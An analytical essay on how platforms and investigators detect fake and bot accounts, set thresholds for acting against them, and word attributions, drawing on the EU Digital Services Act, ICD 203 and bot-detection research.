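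Two things weaken the case. The harms are mostly predictions, which Schroeder and colleagues themselves call "conditional claims". They also expect attackers to train swarms to imitate the statistical patterns of grassroots movements. If the imitation succeeds, a coordination detector will flag a union about as often as a swarm, so an alarm will no longer be evidence of a swarm. A more sensitive detector would then flag more unions as well as more swarms.

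*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* adds that gaps in training data for African languages may limit defences as well as attacks. A detector trained on little Bambara or Amharic could easily label real people writing in those languages as bots, and miss actual bots.

This is a good argument for constant monitoring. Whether to ban people based on the results depends on how sure the platform is.

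### How sure is sure enough?

Let $p$ be the probability that an account is fake, $C$ the cost of acting against it if it belongs to a real person, and $M$ the cost of leaving it alone if it is fake. Acting has an expected cost of $(1-p)C$, because it does damage only if the account is real. Doing nothing has an expected cost of $pM$. Acting is better when

$$(1-p)\,C < p\,M \quad\text{or, rearranged,}\quad p > \frac{C}{C+M}$$

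If falsely accusing a real person is nine times as bad as missing a bot, a platform should act only when the probability that an account is a bot is above 90%. This threshold depends only on the ratio between the two harms, so the platform doesn't have to measure either one separately.

That standard is hard to meet when bots are rare. The odds that an account is fake must reach 9 to 1. If 5% of accounts are fake, the odds start at 1 to 19, so the evidence must be 9 × 19 = 171 times as likely for a fake account as for a real one. The imaginary detector caught 90% of bots and wrongly flagged 5% of people, so its flag was only 18 times as likely for a bot as for a person. To justify acting on its flag alone, it would have to wrongly flag only about 0.5% of people.

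Both costs depend on what the platform does to the account. The table illustrates this with invented costs in arbitrary units. Here, $M$ is the harm each action prevents if the account is fake.

| Action | Cost to a real person ($C$) | Harm prevented ($M$) | Better than doing nothing above | Better than the next mildest action above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friction check | 1 | 5 | 17% | 17% |
| Reach limit | 6 | 6 | 50% | 83% |
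| Ban | 90 | 10 | 90% | 95% |
| Public naming | 600 | 12 | 98% | 99.6% |

A friction check asks the user to do something that is easy for a person and tedious for someone running thousands of accounts. In 2018 Twitter's automated systems were challenging about 10 million accounts a month, for example by asking for a phone number (Fortune, 2018). A check takes a real person a few minutes, so a weak suspicion is enough to justify one. Daisy, whose Botometer probability score might be 41%, should get only a check.

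When a platform limits an account's reach, fewer people see its posts. The owner keeps her friends and photographs but may never learn why nobody replies, and she can't appeal against a limit she doesn't know about. A ban cuts her off from all of it at once, though the platform can restore the account. Nobody can recall a published list of suspected accounts, because other people copy it. Robert Delaware got his Twitter account back, but he received no promise that his name would come off the list of suspected trolls.

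The 90% threshold compares a ban with doing nothing, but a platform could also limit the account's reach. Compared with the limit, a ban prevents four more units of harm if the account is a bot and does 84 more units of harm if it belongs to a real person. This option therefore raises the threshold for a ban to 84/88, or about 95%.

Someone who accepts the argument about AI swarms can use a much larger $M$. If each action prevented ten times as much harm, a ban would be better than doing nothing when $p$ is above 47%, and better than a reach limit when $p$ is above 68%. Much of the disagreement between people who fear bots and people who fear false alarms is about this ratio, and the formula makes that explicit. But if the estimate of $p$ is bad, for example because a raw detector score was treated as a probability, changing the values assigned to the harms won't fix it.

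Any count of the harm also has to include everyone the action affects. If a platform removes a suspicious network of 1,000 accounts that turn out to belong to union members, it has silenced 1,000 people and their campaign.

### What an appeal can repair

Appeals succeed often enough to be worth making. In the first two years of the EU's Digital Services Act, users appealed 165 million moderation decisions and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). These figures cover all kinds of moderation, from nudity to fraud, so they are weak evidence about people mistaken for bots.

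Appeals also can't show how often platforms are wrong. If a platform suspends 1,000 accounts, 100 owners appeal and 30 win, the platform made at least 30 mistakes, assuming the appeals were decided correctly. The other 900 accounts could include hundreds run by real people, or none. Davy's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* illustrates this with Meta's numbers. In late 2024, the company's actions against nudity roughly doubled in a quarter, to 66.6 million. Appeals stayed level, but successful ones more than doubled. That suggests Meta was wrongly removing more posts, but it doesn't show how many, because some groups of users are much more likely to appeal than others.

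A platform that rejects an appeal may also be repeating its first mistake. Europeans can then go to an outside body such as Appeals Centre Europe, which ruled against the platform in 59% of all the cases where it could see the disputed content. It received more than 5,000 eligible complaints about suspended accounts but decided fewer than 150 of them on the evidence, because platforms usually did not send the post that had supposedly broken the rules. Sometimes they sent the user's profile text instead.

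The centre sided with the user in 35% of the cases it could examine. With so few cases, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way, and platforms in effect chose the cases by deciding what to send. When a platform sends nothing, the centre normally finds for the user by default, as it did 7,378 times across all types of dispute. But its decisions don't bind the platforms, so a default win may change nothing. Decisions took 65 days on average. The centre also can't hear disputes about impersonation or hacked accounts, which excludes some of the people whose accounts look most suspicious.

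### What platforms must disclose

The Digital Services Act gives users in the EU several rights that Delaware lacked. The text published by the Council of the EU requires platforms to apply their rules proportionately and with regard to freedom of expression. Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, which reprints part of the Act, sets out their duty to give the user a statement of reasons, including whether they used automated means. Platforms must also accept free appeals for at least six months, and may not decide those appeals by automated means alone. An instant rejection is hard to reconcile with that last rule.

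The Act does not require platforms to give a statement of reasons for "deceptive high-volume commercial content". This exemption makes sense for spammers, but a platform that has mistaken a person for a spammer may believe it owes her no explanation.

Platforms must also publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated systems. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) warned that accuracy, the share of correct decisions, is an unsuitable measure when violations are rare. If 1% of posts break the rules, a system that never flags anything is 99% accurate.

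The first reports in a standard format cover the second half of 2025, and they ask for precision and recall too. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the platforms' figures. These are five of the eight:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
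| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.84% | 99.80% | 98.65% |
| YouTube (users' content) | 98.92% | 86.35% | 0.15% |

Facebook reports perfect accuracy but misses nearly half of violations, and YouTube reports 99% accuracy but misses nearly all of them, as Wei and colleagues had warned.

X's 99.8% precision seems to come from a sample that was mostly violations. For every 100 violations, its system would miss 1.35 and wrongly flag about 0.2 innocent items, or roughly 1.55 errors in total. If those errors are 1.16% of all the items, the sample had about 133 items for every 100 violations, so about three-quarters of it broke the rules. No real platform has such a high share of violations. With the same error rates and a platform where 1% of items broke the rules, precision would be about 63%, and more than a third of the flags would be wrong.

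Snapchat's precision, recall and accuracy figures can't all come from a single set of items. With its precision and recall, a set containing 100 violations would have about 11 errors and at least 106 items, so accuracy would be at least about 89%. Snapchat reported 84%. It may have averaged figures from different countries.

None of these figures is specifically about fake accounts. Facebook and Instagram sent the EU's public database about 237 million statements of reasons in those six months, more than three-quarters of them about accounts. If Facebook's 96% precision applied to those, about 7 million of the decisions would have been mistakes, but outsiders can't check whether it does. X's decisions are even harder to examine. Trujillo and colleagues found that X reported taking 20.87 million actions on its own initiative under its rules, none of which appeared in the database.

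A platform can remedy this without much technical difficulty by drawing a random sample of the accounts it has suspended, having people who don't know the original verdict examine each one, and publishing the share that belonged to real users. Outside experts asked Facebook for precision and recall in 2019, and Davy, a former data scientist in the industry, reports that platforms already calculate such figures for themselves.

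### Proving that someone is human

A platform could ask people to prove that they are human, rather than deciding after the fact. X's "liveness check" does this for suspicious accounts, and Reddit plans something similar. Schroeder and colleagues recommend a broader shift towards cryptographic credentials and other evidence of who or what is behind an account, but they don't consider proof of humanity a complete solution. Millions of people online have no identity documents. Biometric checks put privacy at risk, and criminals can hijack a verified account. Rules that require real names endanger dissidents and whistleblowers.

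Real people who can't pass such a check are its false positives. The table of actions put the harm of a friction check at one unit for a real person, because she could pass it in a few minutes. For someone who can't pass, the check amounts to a ban, at 90 units. If 2% of real people can't pass, the average harm rises from 1 unit to about 2.8, and the threshold for demanding a check rises from 17% to 36%. If 5% can't, the threshold is 52%, which is higher than the threshold for limiting an account's reach. So a platform should find out who fails its check before it treats the check as harmless. If 2% can't pass, a platform with 300 million users that required the check of everyone would shut out six million people.

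Several designs would reduce these burdens. Schroeder and colleagues suggest letting people verify themselves once and then post anonymously, with repeat checks to catch hijacked accounts. They also suggest a symbolic subscription fee to deter botnets, though even a small fee may be a real expense for people in poorer countries. Offering several ways to verify would help most, since someone without a passport may still have a bank account or a friend who can vouch for her.

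Paid trolls would pass even a perfect check that an account is run by a human. So would someone who runs a dozen fake profiles by hand, unless the scheme limited how many accounts one person could verify. Daisy would pass too, so strangers who dislike her views could no longer call her a program, but they could still accuse her of being paid.

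## How should an AI-assisted system report its suspicions?

Proof-of-humanity checks won't settle every case, so platforms, researchers and security companies will keep publishing suspicions formed with the help of software. How they word these suspicions affects how much harm a mistake does and whether outsiders can find it.

### Four verdicts

Calling an account a "bot" can mean that software runs it, that its identity is false, that it coordinates with other accounts, or that it has a hidden sponsor. An AI-assisted system should judge each of these claims separately and give the evidence for each. Two reports from the weeks before the US midterm elections of November 2026 show why.

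Alethea's *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026) describes a new wave of Doppelgänger, a Russian operation that sends readers to copies of real newspapers' websites. *This political season, when you scroll down social media* (2026), from the Atlanta television station WSB-TV, covers an analysis of Georgia's race for governor by Cyabra, the company that produced estimates of fake accounts for Elon Musk in 2022.

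| Claim | Doppelgänger (Alethea) | Georgia (Cyabra) |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | More than 1,000 accounts made about 80 quote-posts a minute between them | Unclear from the word "inauthentic" |
| False identity | Month-old accounts posed as Israelis and French voters | As many as one in four replies on X came from accounts classified as inauthentic |
| Coordination | Posts came in waves timed to the second | Hundreds of accounts showed signs of it, such as posting within seconds of one another |
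| Sponsorship | Two Russian companies, the Social Design Agency and Structura | Unknown |

A reader who doubts one of Alethea's findings can dispute it and still accept the others. Posting speed is poor evidence about a single account. Each of the 1,000 accounts posted about once every 14 minutes. Daisy Fields, the retired nurse, reposts her party's messages by hand every 12 minutes, so a detector that relied on speed alone would flag her before any of them. The better evidence was that most of the accounts had been created in bulk on 5 October and then promoted the same posts.

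WSB-TV asked in its headline how often "a bot" was writing the comments. But Cyabra had called the accounts inauthentic, which doesn't mean that software wrote anything. If the company had listed automation separately, even as "unknown", the station would have been less likely to confuse the two.

### Publishing the base rate

The probability that an account is a bot depends on how common bots are among the accounts checked, so a system that reports this probability should also publish the base rate it assumed. It should publish the likelihood ratio of its evidence too, so that readers who assume a different base rate can calculate their own probability.

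The imaginary detector's flag has a likelihood ratio of 18. If 5% of accounts are bots, the odds that a flagged account is a bot are 18 to 19, a probability of 49%. If the account also shows a second, independent sign that is 10 times as common among bots as among real people, the odds rise to 180 to 19, or 90%.

| Assumed share of bots | After the flag | After the flag and the second sign |
|---|---|---|
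| 1% | 15% | 65% |
| 5% | 49% | 90% |
| 15% | 76% | 97% |

The system should publicly revise its base rate when it learns more. If people check 1,000 random accounts by hand and find 20 bots, 2% is a better assumption than 5%. The probability that an account is a bot is then 27% if it has only the flag, and 79% if it has both signs. Anyone the system listed at 90% is entitled to the new figure.

Multiplying the ratios is only right if the signs are independent. Suppose the detector flags accounts mainly for posting a lot, and the second sign is posting at all hours, which half of bots do but only 5% of people. People who post a lot are also more likely to post at night. If 25% of the people the detector flags post at all hours, the second sign is only twice as common among flagged bots as among flagged people, and the probability that an account with both signs is a bot is 65% instead of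 90%. A system can correct for this by measuring the second sign among accounts the detector has already flagged. Two signs are more likely to be independent if they come from different sources, such as public posts and the platform's private sign-in records.

### Likelihood and confidence

Two accounts can both have a 90% chance of being bots even though one estimate draws on years of records and the other on a single test. US intelligence agencies have a rule for keeping these things apart. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets it out in Intelligence Community Directive 203, or ICD 203, published as ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). Analysts who use words for likelihood must choose them from a fixed scale:

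| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Confidence, unlike likelihood, describes the basis for the judgement, including the quantity and quality of the sources and how well the analysts understand the topic. The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, so that readers don't confuse them. A compliant report on an account might read: "This account is very likely automated. Our confidence in this judgement is low, because it depends on one detector that nobody has tested since 2023."

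The rule came out of the intelligence failure over Iraq's weapons programmes. The National Intelligence University lists the October 2002 estimate of those programmes among those that used confidence language without explaining it. In 2004 Congress required reviews of whether intelligence reports properly expressed their uncertainties, and the first version of ICD 203 followed in 2007. The director approved the standards again in June 2023, according to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*.

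Readers can still find the distinction baffling. In Saylor Academy's *Looking at the Fine Print*, a critic of an earlier official explanation wrote, "I don't know what the IC [intelligence community] means when they talk about confidence." The public is unlikely to understand it better, so a report on suspected bots should always give the reason for its confidence, as the example above does. It should also print the number next to the word, because "unlikely" covers everything from 20% to 45%, and Daisy, at 41%, would want to know where in that range she falls.

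Three of the directive's other requirements suit bot reports. Analysts must assess plausible alternative explanations, which for a cluster of similar accounts would include that they belong to members of a union or a fan club. They should identify evidence that would change their minds, such as records showing that each account has a different owner. They must also say when a judgement differs from one they published earlier.

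### When to give no verdict

A system can leave some accounts unclassified. Suppose the imaginary detector checks 1,000 accounts, 50 of them bots, and that half of the bots and 5% of the people show the second sign, whether or not the detector flags them.

| Signs present | Accounts | Bots among them | Share that are bots | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 24.9 | 22.5 | 90% | Very likely a bot |
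| Flag only | 67.6 | 22.5 | 33% | None |
| Second sign only | 47.6 | 2.5 | 5% | None |
| Neither | 859.9 | 2.5 | 0.3% | Almost certainly a person |

If the system accused everyone the detector flagged, it would accuse 47.5 real people and identify 45 of the 50 bots. If it requires both signs, it accuses 2.4 real people and identifies 22.5 bots. The operators should publish how often the system gives no verdict, because a system that abstains on nearly everything can look very accurate. They should also leave abstentions out of any count of suspected bots, because two-thirds of those with only a flag are people, and counting them would be a milder form of accusation.

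Abstention works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the accounts given a score of 70% are in fact bots. To test this, the system's operators can draw a random sample of accounts that scored around 70% and ask people who haven't seen the scores to judge which ones are bots. With 100 accounts, the margin of error is about nine percentage points. The operators also need to sample low-scoring accounts, because a sample of flagged accounts won't include the bots that the system missed.

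Calibration can fail when conditions change. If bots become rarer but behave as before, only the base rate needs updating. A 70% probability of being a bot that was correct on a test set where half the accounts were bots becomes about 11% on a platform where 5% are. If the bots' behaviour changes, for instance because their operators start using a new language model, the likelihood ratios are wrong too, and correcting them requires newly labelled accounts. Until those are available, the system should report lower confidence or abstain more often.

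### A detector that estimates its own uncertainty

*BotUmc* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector meant to identify when its own judgements are uncertain. A small language model, Llama 3 8B, extracts keywords, emotions and similar details from an account's posts. A graph neural network combines these with the account's profile and its links to other accounts. Yang and colleagues trained two versions of the network to represent the accounts as differently as possible.

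Each version produces an amount of evidence that the account is a bot, $e_b$, and an amount that it is a human, $e_h$. Its uncertainty is

$$U=\frac{2}{e_b+e_h+2}$$

The uncertainty score $U$ is 1 when there is no evidence and 0.1 when there are 18 units of it. Training penalises mistakes more heavily when $U$ is low, and BotUmc uses the verdict of whichever version has the lower uncertainty.

This $U$ is closer to confidence in the ICD 203 sense than to likelihood, because it depends on the total amount of evidence and ignores which way the evidence points. Eighteen units for "bot" and none for "human" give $U = 0.1$, and so do nine units for each. The estimated likelihood that the account is a bot is $(e_b+1)/(e_b+e_h+2)$, which is 95% in the first case and 50% in the second. A user would need to see both $U$ and this likelihood.

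Yang and colleagues tested BotUmc on three standard datasets. The last two columns below follow from the accuracy, share of bots, and F1 score (an average of precision and recall) that they report.

| Dataset | Accuracy | Bots in the test set | Real people flagged | Precision if 5% were bots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cresci-15 | 98.2% | 63.2% | about 3% | about 62% |
| TwiBot-20 | 87.4% | 54.1% | about 21% | about 19% |
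| TwiBot-22 | 72.7% | 29.4% | about 24% | about 12% |

Of the methods compared, BotUmc had the best F1 score on all three datasets. But on TwiBot-22, the largest, a program that labelled every account human would have been 70.6% accurate, only two points below BotUmc. BotUmc also wrongly flagged about a quarter of the real people.

Removing the uncertainty estimate lowered accuracy on TwiBot-20 from 87.6% to 86.8%. Yang and colleagues also found that the less uncertain verdicts were more often right, which must be true for abstention to work. However, BotUmc uses its uncertainty only to choose between its two versions and always gives a verdict. The researchers didn't test how many false alarms would disappear if it withheld the doubtful verdicts, or whether a given $U$ means the same thing on accounts from a different source.

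### Asking a chatbot

Anyone can now paste a stranger's post into a chatbot and ask whether a bot wrote it, but evidence from related tasks suggests that the answer deserves little weight. In Hager and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.6 identified machines 96% of the time when they had no character to play, but only 59% of the time when they did. A judge that reported 95% confidence every time would have been well calibrated on the first set and badly overconfident on the second, with no reliable way to tell which set it was looking at.

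Retraining a language model helps it detect bots, but not enough to support an accusation. La Gatta and colleagues' retrained model had a precision of 71%, which would fall to about 11% if 5% of accounts were bots. That model also had data on whole accounts, while a chatbot may have only one pasted post.

A chatbot will usually explain its answer, and the explanation can look like evidence. A chatbot asked about Daisy might reply that the account posts unusually often, repeats a party's slogans and has no photograph of its owner. All of this could be true, but it is also true of many keen partisans. The same model could probably write an equally fluent case that Daisy is a retired woman with strong opinions and plenty of free time. Unless someone has measured how often each trait appears among bots and among people, the list makes the verdict more persuasive but adds no evidence for it. A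 well-designed system would therefore attach a measured likelihood ratio to each reason or mark the reason as untested.

Popular chatbots could also create a false consensus. If a thousand people ask the same model about Daisy and it has learned a stereotype that fits her, most of them will get the same wrong answer. To Daisy's readers, one model's mistake would look like many independent suspicions.

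When asked about a single post, a chatbot should by default say that it can't tell whether the account is a bot, and briefly list what could help, such as the times of the account's posts over several months. Language models are more useful for describing accounts than for judging them. BotUmc uses Llama only to describe accounts, and its accuracy on TwiBot-20 fell by 0.7 points without this step.

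The same division of labour would suit a model that helps investigators read thousands of posts and draft an attribution. ICD 203 requires analysts to distinguish the information they have from their assumptions and judgements. The model could link each factual statement to a saved post or record that a human can open, and label everything else as inference. Investigators should also ask it for the best innocent explanation before it names a suspect, because once a draft names Russia, for example, the model is likely to keep interpreting the evidence as Russian activity.

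### How investigators word an attribution

In its 2018 announcement about the fake page Resisters, Facebook sorted the evidence on who is behind an operation into four kinds: political motives, coordination with known groups, shared methods, and technical traces. It regarded motives as especially hard for a company to judge, and the Ian56 case, in which a Briton's views made him look like a Russian employee, shows why. ICD 203 covers how sure investigators are and how they should say so. A report needs to state both the kind of evidence and the level of confidence, because readers can't properly weigh "very likely Russian" without knowing whether it is based on a shared server or a shared opinion.

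Recent threat reports vary in how much of this they provide:

- Alethea assesses "with high confidence" that Doppelgänger's operators ran the network it found. It describes technical evidence, including 16 disposable link domains that all led through one redirect server to three cloned news sites.
- DFRLab's *Doppelganger targets US audience on X to discredit Georgian protests* (2024), about protests in the country of Georgia, calls nearly forty accounts "suspicious" and lists the reasons: bot-like activity, stock images, irregular names and overlapping creation dates.
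- DFRLab's *Inauthentic X accounts targeted American and Canadian politicians amid student protests* (2024) reports evidence "possibly linking" a network to one that researchers had exposed earlier.
- Stanford Internet Observatory's *Assessing Inauthentic Networks Commenting on the US Midterms* describes six networks from 2022 as having "technical links to China and Iran".
- ABC News' *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (2026) uses "China-linked" for a long-running influence campaign.

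"Linked" is the weakest of these words. It doesn't indicate how likely the connection is, and it could mean that a government pays the operators, that they live in the country, or that they share its government's opinions. "Technical links" is better because it identifies the kind of evidence. "Suspicious" with a list of reasons is better still because readers can judge the reasons for themselves. However, some of those reasons, such as overlapping creation dates and odd names, are also common among real people who joined during the same news event.

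News reports also add vagueness. 95.5 WSB's *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026) describes videos attacking two Democratic Senate candidates as "believed to be linked to Russia", without saying who believes this. The "likely" in the title is clearer, but on the ICD 203 scale it would leave a 20% to 45% chance that the videos came from somewhere else. The station probably didn't mean anything so exact.

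Many investigators give the size of a network as a minimum. *Digital Yard Signs*, a Clemson University report on a network that used language models to write political replies during the 2024 US campaign, counts "at least 686 accounts, and likely more". A minimum allows for accounts the investigators missed, but not for real people they included by mistake. If 50 of the 686 accounts belonged to real users, "at least 686" could be wrong. A range can allow for both errors.

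### One in four replies in Georgia

The Cyabra finding on Georgia's race for governor would be far more useful with a few more facts. According to WSB-TV, the company attributed "as many as 1 in 4 replies on X" to inauthentic accounts in certain periods, one of which was the week of the debate. To interpret that, a reader would need to know:

1. **The period.** "As many as" describes the highest of several figures, and the share over the whole campaign may have been much lower.
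2. **The numbers.** A quarter of 400 replies and a quarter of 400,000 are very different findings.
3. **The accounts.** If 3,000 people wrote two replies each and 100 fake accounts wrote 20 each, a quarter of the replies would come from 3% of the accounts.
4. **The definition.** "Inauthentic" could refer to software, a stolen photograph or a pseudonym.
5. **The error rates.** If the software caught 90% of fake replies and wrongly flagged 5% of genuine ones, the true share would be about 24%. If it wrongly flagged 22%, the true share would be about 4%.
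6. **A comparison.** If the same software flagged 20% of the replies to a baseball team, most of Georgia's quarter would say little about politics.

Cyabra has sometimes disclosed more than a single percentage. Its *Midterms 2022 Overview* gave ranges of 6–9% inauthentic activity in Georgia's Senate race and 1–3% nationally. In 2024 it also supplied totals. Arab News reported 12,391 inauthentic profiles among 94,363 that supported Donald Trump (13%), and 803 among 10,065 that supported Joe Biden (8%). But other figures attributed to the company are single numbers. GZERO's *Battle of the bots* puts the inauthentic share at 27% of the responses to some of Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's posts, and *Inauthentic social media activity sought to sow distrust in midterms, report finds* (Zimmermann, 2026) puts it at 18.7% of X posts about five races on Election Day. The decimal place is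 misleading because a small change in the software's error rate would move the result by several points.

Cyabra's summaries of its midterm research also differ. The page carrying *How Fake Results Outran the Count on Election Day* mentions coordinated inauthentic accounts in "five of six" competitive races, while a summary beside *Inauthentic Activity in the Run-up to Election Day 2026* refers to coordinated inauthentic activity "in every race". The summaries may use different criteria or come from different stages of the research, but a careful report would explain the difference.

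Outsiders could estimate the error cheaply. Suppose they drew 200 flagged replies at random and examined the accounts behind them. They found 120 accounts with false identities and 50 real people, and couldn't decide about the other 30. They then drew 200 unflagged replies and found four from accounts with false identities. Counting the undecided cases first as real and then as fake, and allowing for sampling error, the share of fake replies would be somewhere between 14% and 24%. With those invented results and an invented total of 52,000 replies, Cyabra could have written:

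> In the week of the debate, 25% of 52,000 replies on X about Georgia's race for governor came from accounts that our software classified as inauthentic, the highest share of any week. After outside researchers checked 400 of the replies, we estimate that 14% to 24% came from accounts with false identities, most likely about 19%. Hundreds of accounts posted within seconds of one another, so some were probably acting together. We did not test whether software wrote the replies. We do not know who ran the accounts, where they were based, or why they attacked both candidates.

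The last sentence is close to what WSB-TV did report, which was that Cyabra's analysis had not established who operated the accounts, from where, or why. That admission is important because rivals are quick to offer their own answers. After Cyabra reported more than 3,100 fake accounts promoting Xavier Becerra in California's race for governor, Tom Steyer's campaign suggested in *New report uncovers coordinated smear campaign involving more than 3,100 fake accounts* that Becerra's own campaign might have run them. Coordination is not evidence of that, since anyone can pay for accounts that praise a politician.

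### Naming people

A system should publish totals and patterns by default, and name an account only when the public needs the name. A report can usually describe a network of 200 accounts without listing them. Similarly, under ICD 203, analysts should include information that identifies a person only where it serves a specific analytic purpose, and agencies must have procedures for correcting errors in that information.

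Even a correct accusation can expose a bystander. The videos that 95.5 WSB described used real people's names and photographs to attack the candidates. An investigator who publishes a screenshot of such a video, or of any fake profile with a stolen picture, shows readers the face of an uninvolved person. Blurring the picture prevents this and takes almost no effort.

Before naming anyone, investigators should contact the person, explain which of the four claims they intend to make, and allow a fixed time for a reply, perhaps a week. They can ask the account's owner to send back a code, as Sky News did with Ian56. A reply proves only that someone controls the account, and a paid troll can reply as easily as Daisy can. Silence proves even less, because people ignore messages from strangers. So investigators should record it without treating it as a sign of guilt. If a warning would let an operator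 destroy evidence, investigators can save the evidence first.

A correction has to reach everyone who received the accusation. A system can ensure this by recording who received each verdict and sending them the correction. It should also keep the old verdict visible beside the new one, with the reason for the change, so that others can learn what kind of mistake it was.

None of these steps lets the public check a platform's claims, because only the platform has the private records. Outsiders need it to share data. In October 2022, less than two weeks before the US midterms, Twitter gave a consortium of researchers six datasets on networks it had tied to China and Iran. Analysts from the Stanford Internet Observatory and DFRLab then published their own report on what the networks had done. Researchers now have less access, as DiResta complained during the Yandex rumours. A useful dataset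 would also include a sample of accounts that the platform had examined and cleared, because researchers can't work out how often its method flags real people if they see only the accounts it removed.

### Would careful reports work?

Journalists and politicians may ignore or misquote hedged findings, as Hamilton 68's makers found when reporters dropped their caveats. A range alone doesn't prevent this, because a reporter given "14% to 24%" can write "up to 24%". Qualifications seem more likely to survive when they are short and part of the claim. 95.5 WSB kept "likely from Russia" in its headline, whereas WSB-TV put a question about bots in its headline and mentioned only in the body of the article that the operators were unknown. Investigators should therefore put their best estimate and the most important caveat in the sentence they most expect people to quote.

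Caution can also turn into evasion. Under ICD 203, analysts should state their main message clearly at the start and not avoid difficult judgements for fear of being wrong. An investigator who has found a shared server and matching domain registrations should say plainly who is responsible, as Alethea did.

Sometimes a careful report would come too late. According to Cyabra, fabricated election results for Michigan and Ohio drew 3.4 million views on Election Day before polls closed. Nobody could have examined the accounts in time, but officials can call such results false without knowing who posted them, because the polls are still open. Platforms can also use mild measures, such as asking an account to pass a quick check, without publishing anything about its owner.

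Openness does help evaders in some ways. An operator who knows that a detector flags accounts with more than fifty posts a day will stay under that limit. Alethea's description of how Doppelgänger hid its reposts from keyword searches may help others copy the trick, though it also helps other investigators find it. But the error rate, the assumed base rate and the share of accounts without a verdict are of little use to evaders, and a wrongly accused person needs those figures most. Investigators can give the exact rules and thresholds to outside auditors in confidence, and publish them once they have stopped using them.
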